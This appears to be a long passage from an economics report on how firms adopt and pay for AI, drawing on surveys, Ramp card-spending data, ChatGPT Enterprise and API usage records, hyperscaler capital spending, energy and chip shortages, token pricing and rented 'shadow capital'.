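Cost was not among the four main reasons firms gave for not using AI. Two of the four are reasons to wait, and a cheaper subscription does little to remove them. The other two are training, which is an investment firms make alongside the technology, and privacy, which is partly a problem that renting creates, as it was with cloud computing.

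Other surveys mostly agree. In the first round of the British survey, *AI Adoption Research* from the government's science and technology department (DSIT), the most common obstacles were that firms saw no need for AI and lacked the skills to use it. Nasstar, a British IT supplier with an interest in selling help, reports in *The AI skills gap uncovered* that 60% cited limited skills in that round and 23% cited cost. The second round, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026*, interviewed 3,503 businesses by telephone. Limited skills, or not understanding what AI could be used for, was again the largest barrier. Ingham reports that it affected 67% of users and 78% of firms planning to start. Among non-users, 65% saw no clear business case. The Australian Government's *AI adoption insights* reports that among Australian businesses that don't intend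 to adopt AI, at least 60% cited low trust and about half cited low relevance, both ahead of high costs.

By contrast, a May 2026 poll commissioned by Enterprise Nation, a British small-business network, found that cost was the top barrier to AI use. It covered decision-makers at 1,320 firms with fewer than 250 employees, the group for which theory predicts that money should matter most. Baslandze and colleagues count every firm with fewer than 500 employees as small, and the firms they surveyed have a finance executive, which a shop with four employees usually doesn't. Both results could therefore be right, with cost a leading barrier for very small firms and a minor one for the rest.

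What these firms mean by cost is less clear. Suppose the wholesaler pays $30 a month for each of its three clerks, or $1,080 a year, and a consultant charges $30,000 to connect the agent to its accounts. The subscription is less than 4% of the first-year bill. A manager who turns the project down could truthfully tick "high cost" because of the consultant's fee, "limited skills" because nobody in the firm can do the consultant's job, or "no clear business case" because the savings don't cover the bill. The same barrier can therefore be recorded under three different answers, and a free subscription would barely reduce it.

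Users' reports about their spending also suggest that the fee is small for now. In the 2026 British survey, 9% of users said that AI had raised their costs, 24% said it had lowered them, and 64% had seen no immediate financial effect. But light use would also produce small bills, and only 14% of businesses considered AI of high or critical importance to their operations. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 65% expected larger AI budgets. If agents take over more work under metered pricing, the fee could become a barrier for firms that hardly notice it today.

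Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, also try to separate lack of money from lack of ability, but they use British data on how firms manage themselves, so they don't depend on managers naming their own barriers. Organisational capital (a firm's management practices and routines) is more closely associated with AI use than with the use of other technologies. Firms that are good at setting targets are more likely to use AI, and so are firms that decentralise product development. These are associations, and well-managed firms may also have more cash. But if money were the main obstacle, one would expect management to matter most for expensive equipment, and it seems to matter more for a technology that firms can rent cheaply.

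Surveys of users and non-users both give an imperfect picture of what stops firms from adopting AI. Users got past whatever barriers they met, so a survey of them misses the barriers that made other firms give up. Non-users can easily look up a subscription price, but they can only guess at the cost of cleaning their data, checking the agent's work and retraining staff, which they may overestimate or overlook. A firm that says AI isn't relevant may be right, or it may never have tried it on the one task where it would help. The share of British firms giving that answer fell from 51% to 38% in a year, which suggests that many had been wrong or that AI had improved enough to become relevant to them.

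## Payment and usage records of AI in firms

A manager answering a survey may not know which departments pay for AI, but card statements and software logs record payments and use without relying on anyone's memory. However, each set of records covers only the customers of the company that keeps it, and that company usually sells AI or something related to it.

### Firms that pay for AI

Ramp issues corporate cards and pays bills for more than 85,000 US businesses. It reads the merchant names and line items on their receipts, and counts a business as an AI adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. By this measure, 55.9% were adopters in September 2026, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier. Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist, reports 56.8% for October in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

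With a ceiling of 100%, the logistic formula gives a *b* of 0.49 for Ramp's rise from 43.8% to 55.9% in a year, which implies a climb from 10% to 90% in nine years. The Census Bureau's latest series gave 0.50 and nine years, although its adoption rate is less than half of Ramp's. If both groups are on the same curve, Ramp's customers are just under three years ahead of American firms in general.

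The share of firms in Ramp's data that pay for AI has not risen steadily. In November 2025 it stayed at 45%, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*, which linked the earlier rise to better models and expected the next rise to need another large improvement in them. Firms could rent AI by the month both before and after the pause, so better models are a likelier reason for the later rise than the payment terms.

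### Why Ramp's rate is so far above the Census rate

The Census Bureau's share was about 25% in October 2026. Some of the gap is because many of Ramp's customers are technology companies and start-ups, and because a business that runs its spending through a newer online platform has already shown that it will try new software.

Differences in industry and firm size can't fully explain the gap, because it also appears within industries and size classes. In the information sector, Ramp's rate was 79.9% in September, while *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites a Census figure of 45% for late March. Ramp finds that half of its small businesses pay for AI, while the Census Bureau finds that fewer than a quarter of firms with under ten employees use it. The dates and size classes don't match exactly, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much. Either Ramp's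 customers are unusual even for their industry and size, or the two methods count different things.

Ramp and the Census Bureau measure AI adoption differently. Ramp counts a business as an adopter in any month when it makes an AI payment of any size, so a company of 500 people qualifies if one designer has a $20 subscription. The person who answers the Census Bureau's question may not know about that subscription.

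Free tools have the opposite effect. Ramp can't see a free chatbot or an employee's personal account, so it probably undercounts AI use among its own customers. It may also miss AI included in other software. If our wholesaler's accounting supplier added an agent at no separate charge, AI might not appear on the bill. Counting these uses would widen the gap with the Census Bureau.

The Census rate is the better guide to how many American firms use AI, while Ramp's is a better guide to how many early-adopting firms will pay for it. Averaging the two would give about 40%, which doesn't describe any group of firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, treats Ramp's customers as all businesses, which is just as misleading.

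*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares both rates with a third widely used figure, which is higher than either. It comes from a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and 36% of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

### What those firms spend

In June 2026 Ramp shifted its attention from counting AI adopters to measuring spending per employee because, as it wrote in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". Its own index doesn't support that, since the share is still below 60% and rises by a percentage point a month or less. But spending does show differences between firms that the adoption rate counts as the same.

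| Monthly AI spending per employee, among firms that pay | Median firm | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 index | $11.38 | $611 | $7,449 |
| August 2026, revised | $14.74 | $740 | $8,568 |
| September 2026 | $15.70 | $813 | $9,568 |
| October 2026, first estimate | $16.32 | $801 | about $10,200 |

The figures for the top groups are medians within each group. Between the June index and October, the median rose 43%, the top 10% rose 31% and the top 1% rose about 37%, though Ramp also added customers over that time. The top 1% still spend more than 600 times as much per employee as the median firm.

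The median of $16.32 per employee leaves out the 43% of Ramp's customers that paid nothing in October. It is about half of the $30 a month that small firms told Baslandze and colleagues they planned to spend in 2026, although that figure included training. At $30 a seat, the median would buy seats for just over half of a firm's staff.

Even spending per employee is only a rough guide to how deeply a firm uses AI. Our wholesaler, with 60 office staff, could spend $1,200 a month on 40 seats that people open once a week to polish an email, or on an agent that enters 4,000 invoices at 30 cents each and takes over most of a clerk's job. Ramp would record $20 per employee in both cases. Cheap seats can therefore spread quickly through thousands of firms while little of the firms' work moves to AI, and neither the adoption rate nor the median bill would show this.

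Very high AI spending doesn't always mean that a firm's own staff have handed over their work to AI. Ramp's measure includes tokens and rented AI chips as well as subscriptions, according to TechInformed. A five-person start-up that sells a chatbot to thousands of firms pays for all the tokens they use, so its spending per employee is very high even though the chatbot is doing those firms' work.

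Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) found that the quarter of its customers that spent most on AI more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025. Revenue grew 15% at customers that spent nothing on AI, although the two groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT. This is weak evidence that AI caused the growth. Fast-growing firms have more money for AI, and companies that sell AI products would both spend heavily on AI and grow quickly.

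### The fall in August

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that spending per employee among the top 1% of firms fell by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Ramp advised caution because the group contains only about 480 firms, which makes its figure volatile, and because many engineers take holidays in August. Late transactions could also change the result. They had just led Ramp to raise its July figure from about $7,400 to about $8,000.

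The warning about late transactions mattered most. Ramp's index now shows $8,568 for August, which is 19% above the first estimate and higher than the July figure from which spending had reportedly fallen. Ramp may have revised July again as well, so we can't be sure that spending rose. But the reported fall probably appeared because July's billing data was more complete than August's at the time. October's $10,200 is also a first estimate, so it may be revised too.

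The average price that Ramp's customers paid for a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. OpenAI and Anthropic had cut their prices, and some firms had made a cheaper model the default for all staff. In the week ending 23 October, customers used 37.1% more tokens than four weeks earlier but spent only 8.9% more on them, so the average price fell another 21% in four weeks (1.089 / 1.371 = 0.79).

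An average like this mixes price cuts with changes in which models firms choose. The research institute Epoch AI instead looks at the price of a fixed level of performance and finds that it is falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Spending probably understates the recent growth in the work done with AI, because prices are falling. If the price of entering an invoice halves, a wholesaler's AI bill for the same work also halves. Token counts avoid this problem but may well overstate the growth, because an agent that rereads a long file at every step uses many tokens to finish one task.

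### Where the heavy use is

Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. Most of these businesses are technology, finance and technical service companies backed by venture capital. Suppose 100 firms spend a total of $100 on AI, with one firm spending $80 and the others splitting the rest evenly. If the largest spender stopped using AI, the adoption rate would fall by one point and total spending by 80%. If 50 of the others stopped, the adoption rate would halve and total spending would fall by about 10%.

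The spending is also concentrated within firms. Engineering teams made up 72% of the October spending that Ramp could attribute to a department, mostly because of coding agents, which write and change software. Programmers started using generative AI earlier than other employees. Okta, whose software manages employees' logins, identifies GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, as the first generative AI product to succeed widely in large firms. That was in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released.

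Software development also needs less complementary investment than most office work. The code is already in files that an agent can read, older versions are easy to restore, and automated tests can catch many mistakes. The wholesaler's invoices have few of these advantages, and one clerk keeps the rule about price differences in her head. This probably explains why engineering teams could use the same rented models much more heavily than other departments do.

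But the pattern may be starting to change. Customer service and support teams made up 0.8% of the classified spending in June and 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks firms may be running chatbots for their customers. Engineers were using AI more, but engineering's spending was below its summer peak because tokens had become cheaper. Kharazian still sees weak growth outside the top 1% and the sectors it comes from.

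### ChatGPT Enterprise

Ramp's data show what firms pay for AI, while a supplier's records can show how its customers use it. *How Organizations Use AI* uses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy centrally for their staff, to count output tokens, the units of text that the system produces. Output tokens grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that had already adopted by June 2025.

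Firms that were already customers in June 2025 used about four times as much AI in March 2026, a rise of about 17% a month. Newer customers added about three times the June 2025 total, so existing customers account for about half of the growth. This is the strongest evidence so far that a firm's AI use grows after it signs up. A survey that asked those firms whether they used AI would have recorded no change.

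Growth in use sped up in early 2026 among all groups of customers, whether they had adopted AI a few months or two years earlier. This fits better with a change that reached all customers at once, such as better models or new features, than with each firm learning and reorganising at its own pace. If firms had increased their use mainly through such learning, growth should have sped up first among the early adopters.

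OpenAI produced the study. Three of its five researchers work there, and the other two were paid contractors. We can't tell from a sevenfold increase how high use was to begin with, and output tokens also grow when answers get longer. Chat and other non-agent tools produced the overwhelming majority of the tokens, although the product increasingly included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The growth therefore shows employees asking for more help, and is weak evidence of how fast firms hand whole processes to agents.

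The records also show which firms adopted. The study matched the accounts to the financial reports of American public companies:

| Median company, 2024 | Adopters of ChatGPT Enterprise | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Research and development spending | $113 million | $10 million |

The researchers measured past investment in organisation using selling, general and administrative expenses, which cover management, marketing and internal systems. They added up each company's past spending and wrote off 20% of the total each year, so a firm that always spent $10,000 per employee would have a stock of about $50,000 per employee. They measured this stock in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A firm with 2.7 times as much per employee was about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt AI. Without technology companies and other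 research-heavy sectors, the difference was 1 point and no longer statistically significant.

Firms with more buildings and machinery per employee were generally less likely to adopt, after the study controlled for their size and other finances. This fits the view that AI depends more on earlier investment in organisation than on physical capital. The result is only an association, and some of the non-adopters may use a competing provider's AI, which would make the comparison less reliable.

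Big companies were more likely to sign up but used the product less per employee. The study suggests the lower use may be partly mechanical, since a central contract can cover a large workforce in which only some people have a use for the product. The lower use also fits the prediction that subscribers start with small orders. Subscriptions should matter most to small private firms, but the study left them out.

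Use was broad within firms. Among 1,764 organisations studied six months after adoption, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly users in the average organisation, and engineers and other technical staff about 11%, though many users had no job title on record. Early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same firm. More than half of users wrote or edited documentation with AI in a given week. People can change how they do this work on their own, as the office workers in the Copilot trial did with email.

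### Automated use and the working week

A company can also connect its own software to a model through an application programming interface (API). The software sends the model a task and receives the result without anyone typing into a chat window. This is closer to what people mean by AI taking over work.

Appel and colleagues analysed a large part of the traffic through Anthropic's API in 2025. They found that 77% of business uses followed an automation pattern, in which the user hands the model a complete task or gives it feedback until the task is done. Among people chatting with Claude on its website, the share was about 50%. Coding and office administration were more common through the API than on the website, where people used Claude more for writing and education.

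The 77% is a share of what firms send through the API, so it doesn't measure how much of their work they have automated. A retailer that uses the API only to sort customers' emails into folders would count as fully automated. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that in Anthropic's later data, automated business traffic was still concentrated in a limited set of tasks. By November 2025, the automated share of chat conversations had fallen to 45%, while 52% were collaborative.

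Appel and colleagues also found that the tasks firms sent most often tended to cost more than the rarer ones. They conclude that price matters less to firms than what the model can do and what the task is worth. But they compared tasks at one time and did not observe what happened when a price changed. Firms may run expensive tasks often because those tasks are the most valuable, but they might still cut back if the price doubled.

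Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, tests whether agents work on their own by comparing token use across days of the week. Agents that ran around the clock would use a seventh of their weekly tokens, or 14.3%, on Sundays. In the third quarter of 2026, businesses on Ramp used 6.3% of their tokens on Sundays, down from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and close to Sunday's 6.5% share of their card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

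The test has limits. If employees' own use followed the card pattern, with 6.5% falling on Sundays, and agents ran evenly through the week, with 14.3% on Sundays, then the 9.8% Sunday share in late 2025 would mean that agents had produced 42% of all tokens and had since stopped almost completely. More likely, enthusiasts at start-ups worked weekends in 2025, and more ordinary businesses have joined since.

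An agent may also do a lot of work without working on Sundays. Suppliers send most of their invoices on weekdays, so an agent that processed all of them would still do little on weekends. An engineer who starts ten agents on a Monday morning and checks their work at lunch has delegated several hours of work within office hours. The data are good evidence against large numbers of agents running around the clock, but weaker evidence about how much each employee delegates, which can grow a great deal without changing the weekly pattern.

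### What large companies tell investors

Payment and usage records miss AI that companies have built into their operations in other ways. Yu and colleagues looked for it in the annual reports that large American companies in the S&P 500 index must file with the securities regulator. The law forbids materially false statements in these filings, which should discourage exaggeration.

The researchers selected the paragraphs that mentioned AI and had a language model score each company from 1 to 5. A company scored 1 if it was not using AI, 3 if AI was part of particular products or processes, 4 if it used AI in production and expected financial results from it, and 5 if AI was central to its strategy and finances. The researchers then checked the scores by hand.

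In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. Only 5% had scored 4 or 5 in 2022. Technology companies made up about two thirds of those that scored 5, or roughly 37 of 55. Among the other 425 or so companies, about 18 scored 5, or 4%. By comparison, 35% of American firms with 250 or more employees told the Census Bureau in March 2026 that they used AI in some business function.

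These scores measure how important AI is to a company's business, which can differ from how much of its staff's work AI does. Meta scored 5 because its products use AI throughout. An insurer whose clerks use AI all day might have no reason to mention it to investors. The scores also stop at 2025, before the latest agents came out.

Companies with higher scores had higher profit margins, after a dip in the early stages of adoption. But they didn't earn more revenue per employee or spend more of their revenue on buildings and equipment. Fewer than six technology companies accounted for the very large investments. These are only associations, but the last result is what one would expect if most large companies rent their AI and a few suppliers buy the equipment.

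## Supplier accounts and the capital that users no longer buy

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They own many of the data centres that other companies rent, and use the rest themselves. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects their plans for the whole year:

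| Planned capital spending for 2026, $ billion | January forecast | October forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (an estimate) | 170 |

The October figures total $720 billion to $740 billion, nearly three times what the four companies spent in 2024. Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

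Much of the money goes to the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110% in a year. Its gross margin was about 75%, so a chip that sells for $40,000 costs roughly $10,000 to make. Part of what suppliers pay for capacity is therefore due to scarcity, and that part could fall quickly if rival chips became good enough.

These companies can raise money far more easily than the farmers who lacked $50 for a reaper, but their spending has begun to reduce the cash they have left. Over the twelve months to September 2026, they had $62 billion after running costs and capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. A 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, argues that data-centre investment has grown too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets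 and now depends on capital markets. If investors lose confidence, construction will slow even when customers still want to rent.

### Electricity, memory and time

The capital that users no longer buy also needs electricity. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the IEA's November 2026 projection that data centres worldwide will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double today's level. The projection assumes governments' stated policies, according to *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts the associated spending at $4 trillion and counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts. At full power all year, these sites would use about 440 terawatt-hours.

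The earlier IEA report projected that data centres' electricity use would rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, and that use by AI-focused data centres would triple. Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year, half the 50% growth those AI-focused data centres had in 2025. The IEA cites shortages as the reason it did not expect faster growth in the next few years, despite booming investment.

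High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy, is in short supply, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor and its memory on one base, is also in short supply. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists both alongside gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines, on a timeline that runs to six years.

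A large data centre typically takes two to three years to build, while a new high-voltage line in a rich country takes four to eight. In Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, the utility Dominion warned in 2024 that large new sites might wait up to seven years for power. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are stuck in connection queues. Data centres are probably a minority of that total, which also includes wind farms, solar parks and batteries, but all these projects compete for the same engineers and equipment. The same report estimates that better use of existing grids and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them fairly soon.

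Suppliers can sometimes avoid the queue. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days, and powered them partly with gas turbines brought in on trailers. This supplier-side retrofit saved years. The approach is hard to copy widely because orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and turbines are now scarce too. The IEA calculates that a site that makes its own power also needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand.

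Money can't always shorten these waits. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked enough finished buildings with power. Fitzgerald reports that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

### Why agents cost more to serve than ordinary software

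When a clerk saves an invoice in a rented accounting program, the provider's server might perform ten million simple calculations, which cost a tiny fraction of a cent. The provider spent its money on writing the program and can add another thousand customers with barely any new equipment, so it can charge each customer a flat fee with little regard for how much they use it.

A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token it uses a large share of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. If it uses 100 billion of them, with one multiplication and one addition each, a single token takes 200 billion calculations, as much arithmetic as saving 20,000 invoices.

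An agent also reads far more than it writes. At every step, the model processes its instructions, the documents and a record of its work so far, then chooses the next action. Providers store the results of earlier processing so that the model doesn't have to repeat it, and they usually charge much less for the repeated text. But the stored results take up memory, which is the component in shortest supply.

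The following example puts a price on an hour of this work. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps an hour and handles an average of 50,000 tokens at each step, most of them repeated. It then uses 5 million tokens an hour. At $0.68 per million, the average that Ramp's customers paid in early September 2026:

cost of an agent-hour = 5 million tokens × $0.68 per million = $3.40

Keeping one agent running for a worker's 2,000-hour year would cost the employer $6,800, or about $570 a month. A $30 monthly subscription would cover less than nine hours of agent time. For a million such workers, the bill would be $6.8 billion a year. For 100 million, it would be $680 billion, close to this year's capital spending by the four large companies.

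The example also gives a rough estimate of the equipment the employer no longer has to buy. Suppose half of the fee pays for the use of hardware, and a year's rental is 55% of the hardware's price, as in the earlier example of a machine whose price falls by 30% a year. The provider then needs about $6,200 of equipment for each worker (3,400 / 0.55). The wholesaler would need under $19,000 of equipment for its three clerks, but it couldn't buy that little, because a server with eight leading AI chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Renting removes this problem for the wholesaler, but the provider still has to finance about $6.2 billion of equipment for every million workers.

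Both assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The strongest models cost several times the average price, and a coding agent that works through a large program can use far more than 5 million tokens an hour. The annual cost per worker changes as follows:

| Average price per million tokens | 1 million tokens an hour | 5 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.68 | $1,360 | $6,800 | $68,000 |
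| $0.068 | $136 | $680 | $6,800 |

### How the cost reached customers

Consumers were the first to run into the shortage of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had run out of them, and it offered its new GPT-4.5 model first to subscribers paying $200 a month. A month later it limited ChatGPT's new image generator because demand was overloading its chips. The agent Manus launched that March by invitation only, and its makers soon reported a waiting list of about two million people. Like the households waiting for a rented robot in Shanghai, these people could afford the service but had to wait for a machine.

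The change was greatest in coding tools, where agents run longest. The code editor Cursor charged $20 a month for 500 requests to the strongest models, but it paid for most of its models by the token, so it bore the extra cost of long agent sessions. In June 2025 it replaced the 500 requests with $20 worth of use at the model makers' token prices. Some customers used up this allowance in days and received unexpected bills, and in July the company apologised and offered refunds.

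GitHub made the same move in two steps. From June 2025 its $10-a-month Copilot plan included 300 "premium" requests, and each extra request cost 4 cents. But a request could be a one-line question or an agent session lasting hours. In April 2026 GitHub paused new sign-ups for its individual paid plans, and in June it switched to credits, which users spend according to the number of tokens they use.

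Anthropic kept its flat fees for the coding agent Claude Code but added weekly limits in August 2025. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, and said that one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the service. Limiting a few heavy users can save a provider a lot of money. Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $20 a month, 95 of them use $10 worth of computing, and the other five use $300 worth. The provider takes in $2,000 and spends $2,450. If it caps the heavy users at $100 each, it spends $1,450, and the other 95 customers are unaffected.

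Companies that pay by the token carry this risk themselves. In spring 2026 Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had already used up its AI budget for the year, mainly because its engineers had adopted coding agents so quickly. An employer that buys 1,000 seats at $30 a month knows its bill will be $360,000 a year. If the same employees each run an agent for 20 hours a month at $3.40 an hour, the metered bill comes to $816,000 a year, and the employer can't be sure of that total in advance.

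An unexpected bill that large goes to the finance department, which may set a cap or ask each team to justify its use. This brings back some of the approval process that managers avoided with a small subscription, though later than for a purchase, when the firm has already tried the agent and has some idea of its value. Metering may therefore slow down the firms that are trying to hand over the most work. A flat fee with a weekly limit has a similar effect, since it stops the people who have found the most uses for the tool.

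### Falling prices and rising use

The case for ignoring these costs is that they keep falling. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently dropped at least tenfold a year. A simple text query now uses less electricity than a television running for the time it takes to answer. Replacing every conventional internet search in the world with a simple AI query would use under 4 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what data centres use today. According to Fitzgerald, Meta told investors that its Muse AI was very expensive to run but that it expected to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year.

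But users' tasks change. The IEA finds that agents, reasoning models and video generators can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. If one request in a hundred becomes an agent task that uses 1,000 times the energy, average energy per request rises about 11-fold (0.99 + 0.01 × 1,000), which more than cancels a tenfold gain in efficiency.

The table of costs per worker shows the same trade-off. A tenfold fall in price cuts the annual cost of an agent that uses 5 million tokens an hour from $6,800 to $680. If the worker then runs ten agents, or gives one agent jobs that need ten times as many tokens, the cost returns to $6,800. The worker gets much more done for the money, but the provider still has to build more capacity.

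Whether total spending rises when the price falls depends on how strongly use responds to price. If the price halves and use doubles, spending stays the same. Among Ramp's customers in October 2026, spending rose because token use grew more than enough to offset the lower price. These customers would have used more tokens anyway as models improved, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the growth came from lower prices.

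### Capital built upstream and rented downstream

*Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), offers a framework for this arrangement. It divides the economy into an upstream sector that produces AI capital (software, trained models, data) and a downstream sector that uses it. A downstream firm's output depends on its AI capital, other capital, workers and organisational capital. Organisational capital comes from complementary investment and must grow alongside AI capital before the firm gets the full benefit.

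Upstream companies use AI to write code and develop new models, so each improvement lowers the cost of the next. Downstream firms see only a falling price, and their speed of response depends on how fast they reorganise. The framework therefore predicts a lasting gap between what AI could do at current prices and what firms do with it.

When firms rent, national accounts record the capital in the wrong place. Suppose our wholesaler pays $10,000 a year for AI. At an annual rental of 55% of the hardware's price, this pays for the use of about $18,000 of capital. The accounts treat the fee as something used up in the year, like electricity, and credit the equipment to the provider. Bontadini and colleagues would call the $18,000 shadow capital, because the wholesaler uses it but it never appears among the wholesaler's investments.

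The error makes AI look less important in wholesaling than it is and makes providers look more profitable than they are. Across the whole economy the two mistakes roughly cancel out, unless providers earn more than a normal return, in which case capital's share of income will look too high. A 2025 revision of the international accounting standards partly fixes this by treating some long contracts for dedicated cloud hardware as investment by the customer. It does not do the same for subscriptions or per-token payments, which are how most firms buy AI.

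An economist who compares AI with earlier technologies by measuring how much capital each firm owns will find very little AI, however much firms use it. Electrification may have created a milder version of this problem. When factories bought power from utilities in the 1910s and 1920s, the generators counted as the utilities' capital, which would have made the manufacturers' own capital look more productive.

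Bontadini and colleagues propose watching the rental price instead. It follows the formula in the section on theory, except that they measure the price of AI capital against the prices of what downstream firms sell, and adjust it for quality. That relative price falls at a rate with three parts:

rate of fall = inflation downstream + growth in capability + fall in the price per unit

Suppose that, in continuous annual rates, downstream prices rise 3%, the useful work done per token rises 40%, and the price per token falls 30%. The relative price of AI capital then falls at a continuous rate of 73% a year, so it roughly halves in twelve months. A price index that ignored capability would miss more than half of the fall.

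If suppliers compete, the rent falls as fast as the cost of building the capital, so statisticians can track that cost from subscription and token prices without data from inside the data centres. The rent falls before firms have reorganised, so it should signal diffusion that is still to come. How a lower rent affects spending depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how readily firms swap labour for AI. If the rent halves and wages don't change, AI capital per worker rises by a factor of 2^*σ*. With *σ* at 1.5, it grows 2.8-fold and spending on AI rises 41% relative to wages. With *σ* at 0.5, it grows 1.4-fold and spending on AI falls 29% relative to wages.

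The paper's price index alone points to extensive diffusion in the coming years. Its estimates of how firms substitute between inputs are less encouraging. They fit an economy that has invested too little in organisation, where AI mostly improves tasks that weren't limiting output.

The signal also depends on suppliers charging what the capital costs and serving everyone who will pay. A provider that limits its heaviest users each week is rationing supply at the posted price, so the price makes AI look more available than it is. Some providers probably sell below cost to win customers, and they can raise prices later. Bontadini and colleagues collect figures for 2025, which they warn are only rough, that show suppliers' spending far ahead of their income. Worldwide sales of AI chips came to about $180 billion, while AI applications, models, tools and cloud services together brought in about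 $72 billion.

### Pooled machines

A supplier can serve many firms with much less equipment than the firms would need if each bought its own. Suppose each of 100 firms needs 10 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and wants enough to cover demand three standard deviations above the average. Each firm would buy 40 servers, for a total of 4,000. If demand varies independently across firms, their combined demand averages 1,000 servers with a standard deviation of 100 (10 × √100), so a shared data centre needs 1,300 to provide the same margin.

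Sharing a chip among customers also lowers the cost of AI, because the chip spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory and can use one reading to produce a token for each of many customers at once. A firm running one agent on its own chip would pay for the whole reading.

Most offices use AI mainly during the working week, as Ramp's data show, so their demand rises and falls together. Providers can fill some of the quiet hours by serving customers in other time zones, training new models, or doing work that can wait. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge half price for requests that customers will wait up to a day for. A wholesaler could have its invoices matched overnight on those terms, but a programmer who checks an agent's work every few minutes needs the chips during working hours, when most other customers need them too.

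Suppliers can also build before customers arrive, which a farmer saving for a tractor couldn't do. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun, according to Fitzgerald. Meta has agreed to lease data centres in Texas from 2028 and Louisiana from 2029. Building early is risky. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so if demand comes two years late, a third of their working life is gone. With prices falling 30% a year, a competitor can by then buy equivalent servers for about half the price.

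Demand has arrived on time so far. Alphabet and Microsoft both reported strong cloud growth in October (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*), and providers were still limiting heavy users in 2026. The remaining delay therefore comes more from physical construction than from finance, and its length can be roughly estimated. The median firm among Ramp's paying customers spends about $16 a month per employee, enough for roughly five agent-hours in the earlier example. Moving every user from 5 hours a month to 40 would take eight times the capacity. If electricity for AI grows 25% a year and the energy needed per token halves each year, capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, and an eightfold increase takes a little over two years. With the tenfold yearly efficiency gains that the IEA reports, it takes less than one. Both estimates are too short if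 agents come to need more tokens for each hour of work, or if training new models takes up much of the new capacity.

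## Forecasts of how fast AI agents will spread

If suppliers can multiply their capacity eightfold in a year or two, the typical firm won't wait long for supply. How fast AI agents spread will then depend on how soon firms find work for the agents and trust them to do it. Forecasters who agree that AI is cheap to start using still differ by decades on how long that will take.

### Why use lags behind access

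Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They describe four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, each stage has its own speed limit. Renting makes it easier for people to start using the products but doesn't help organisations and laws adapt.

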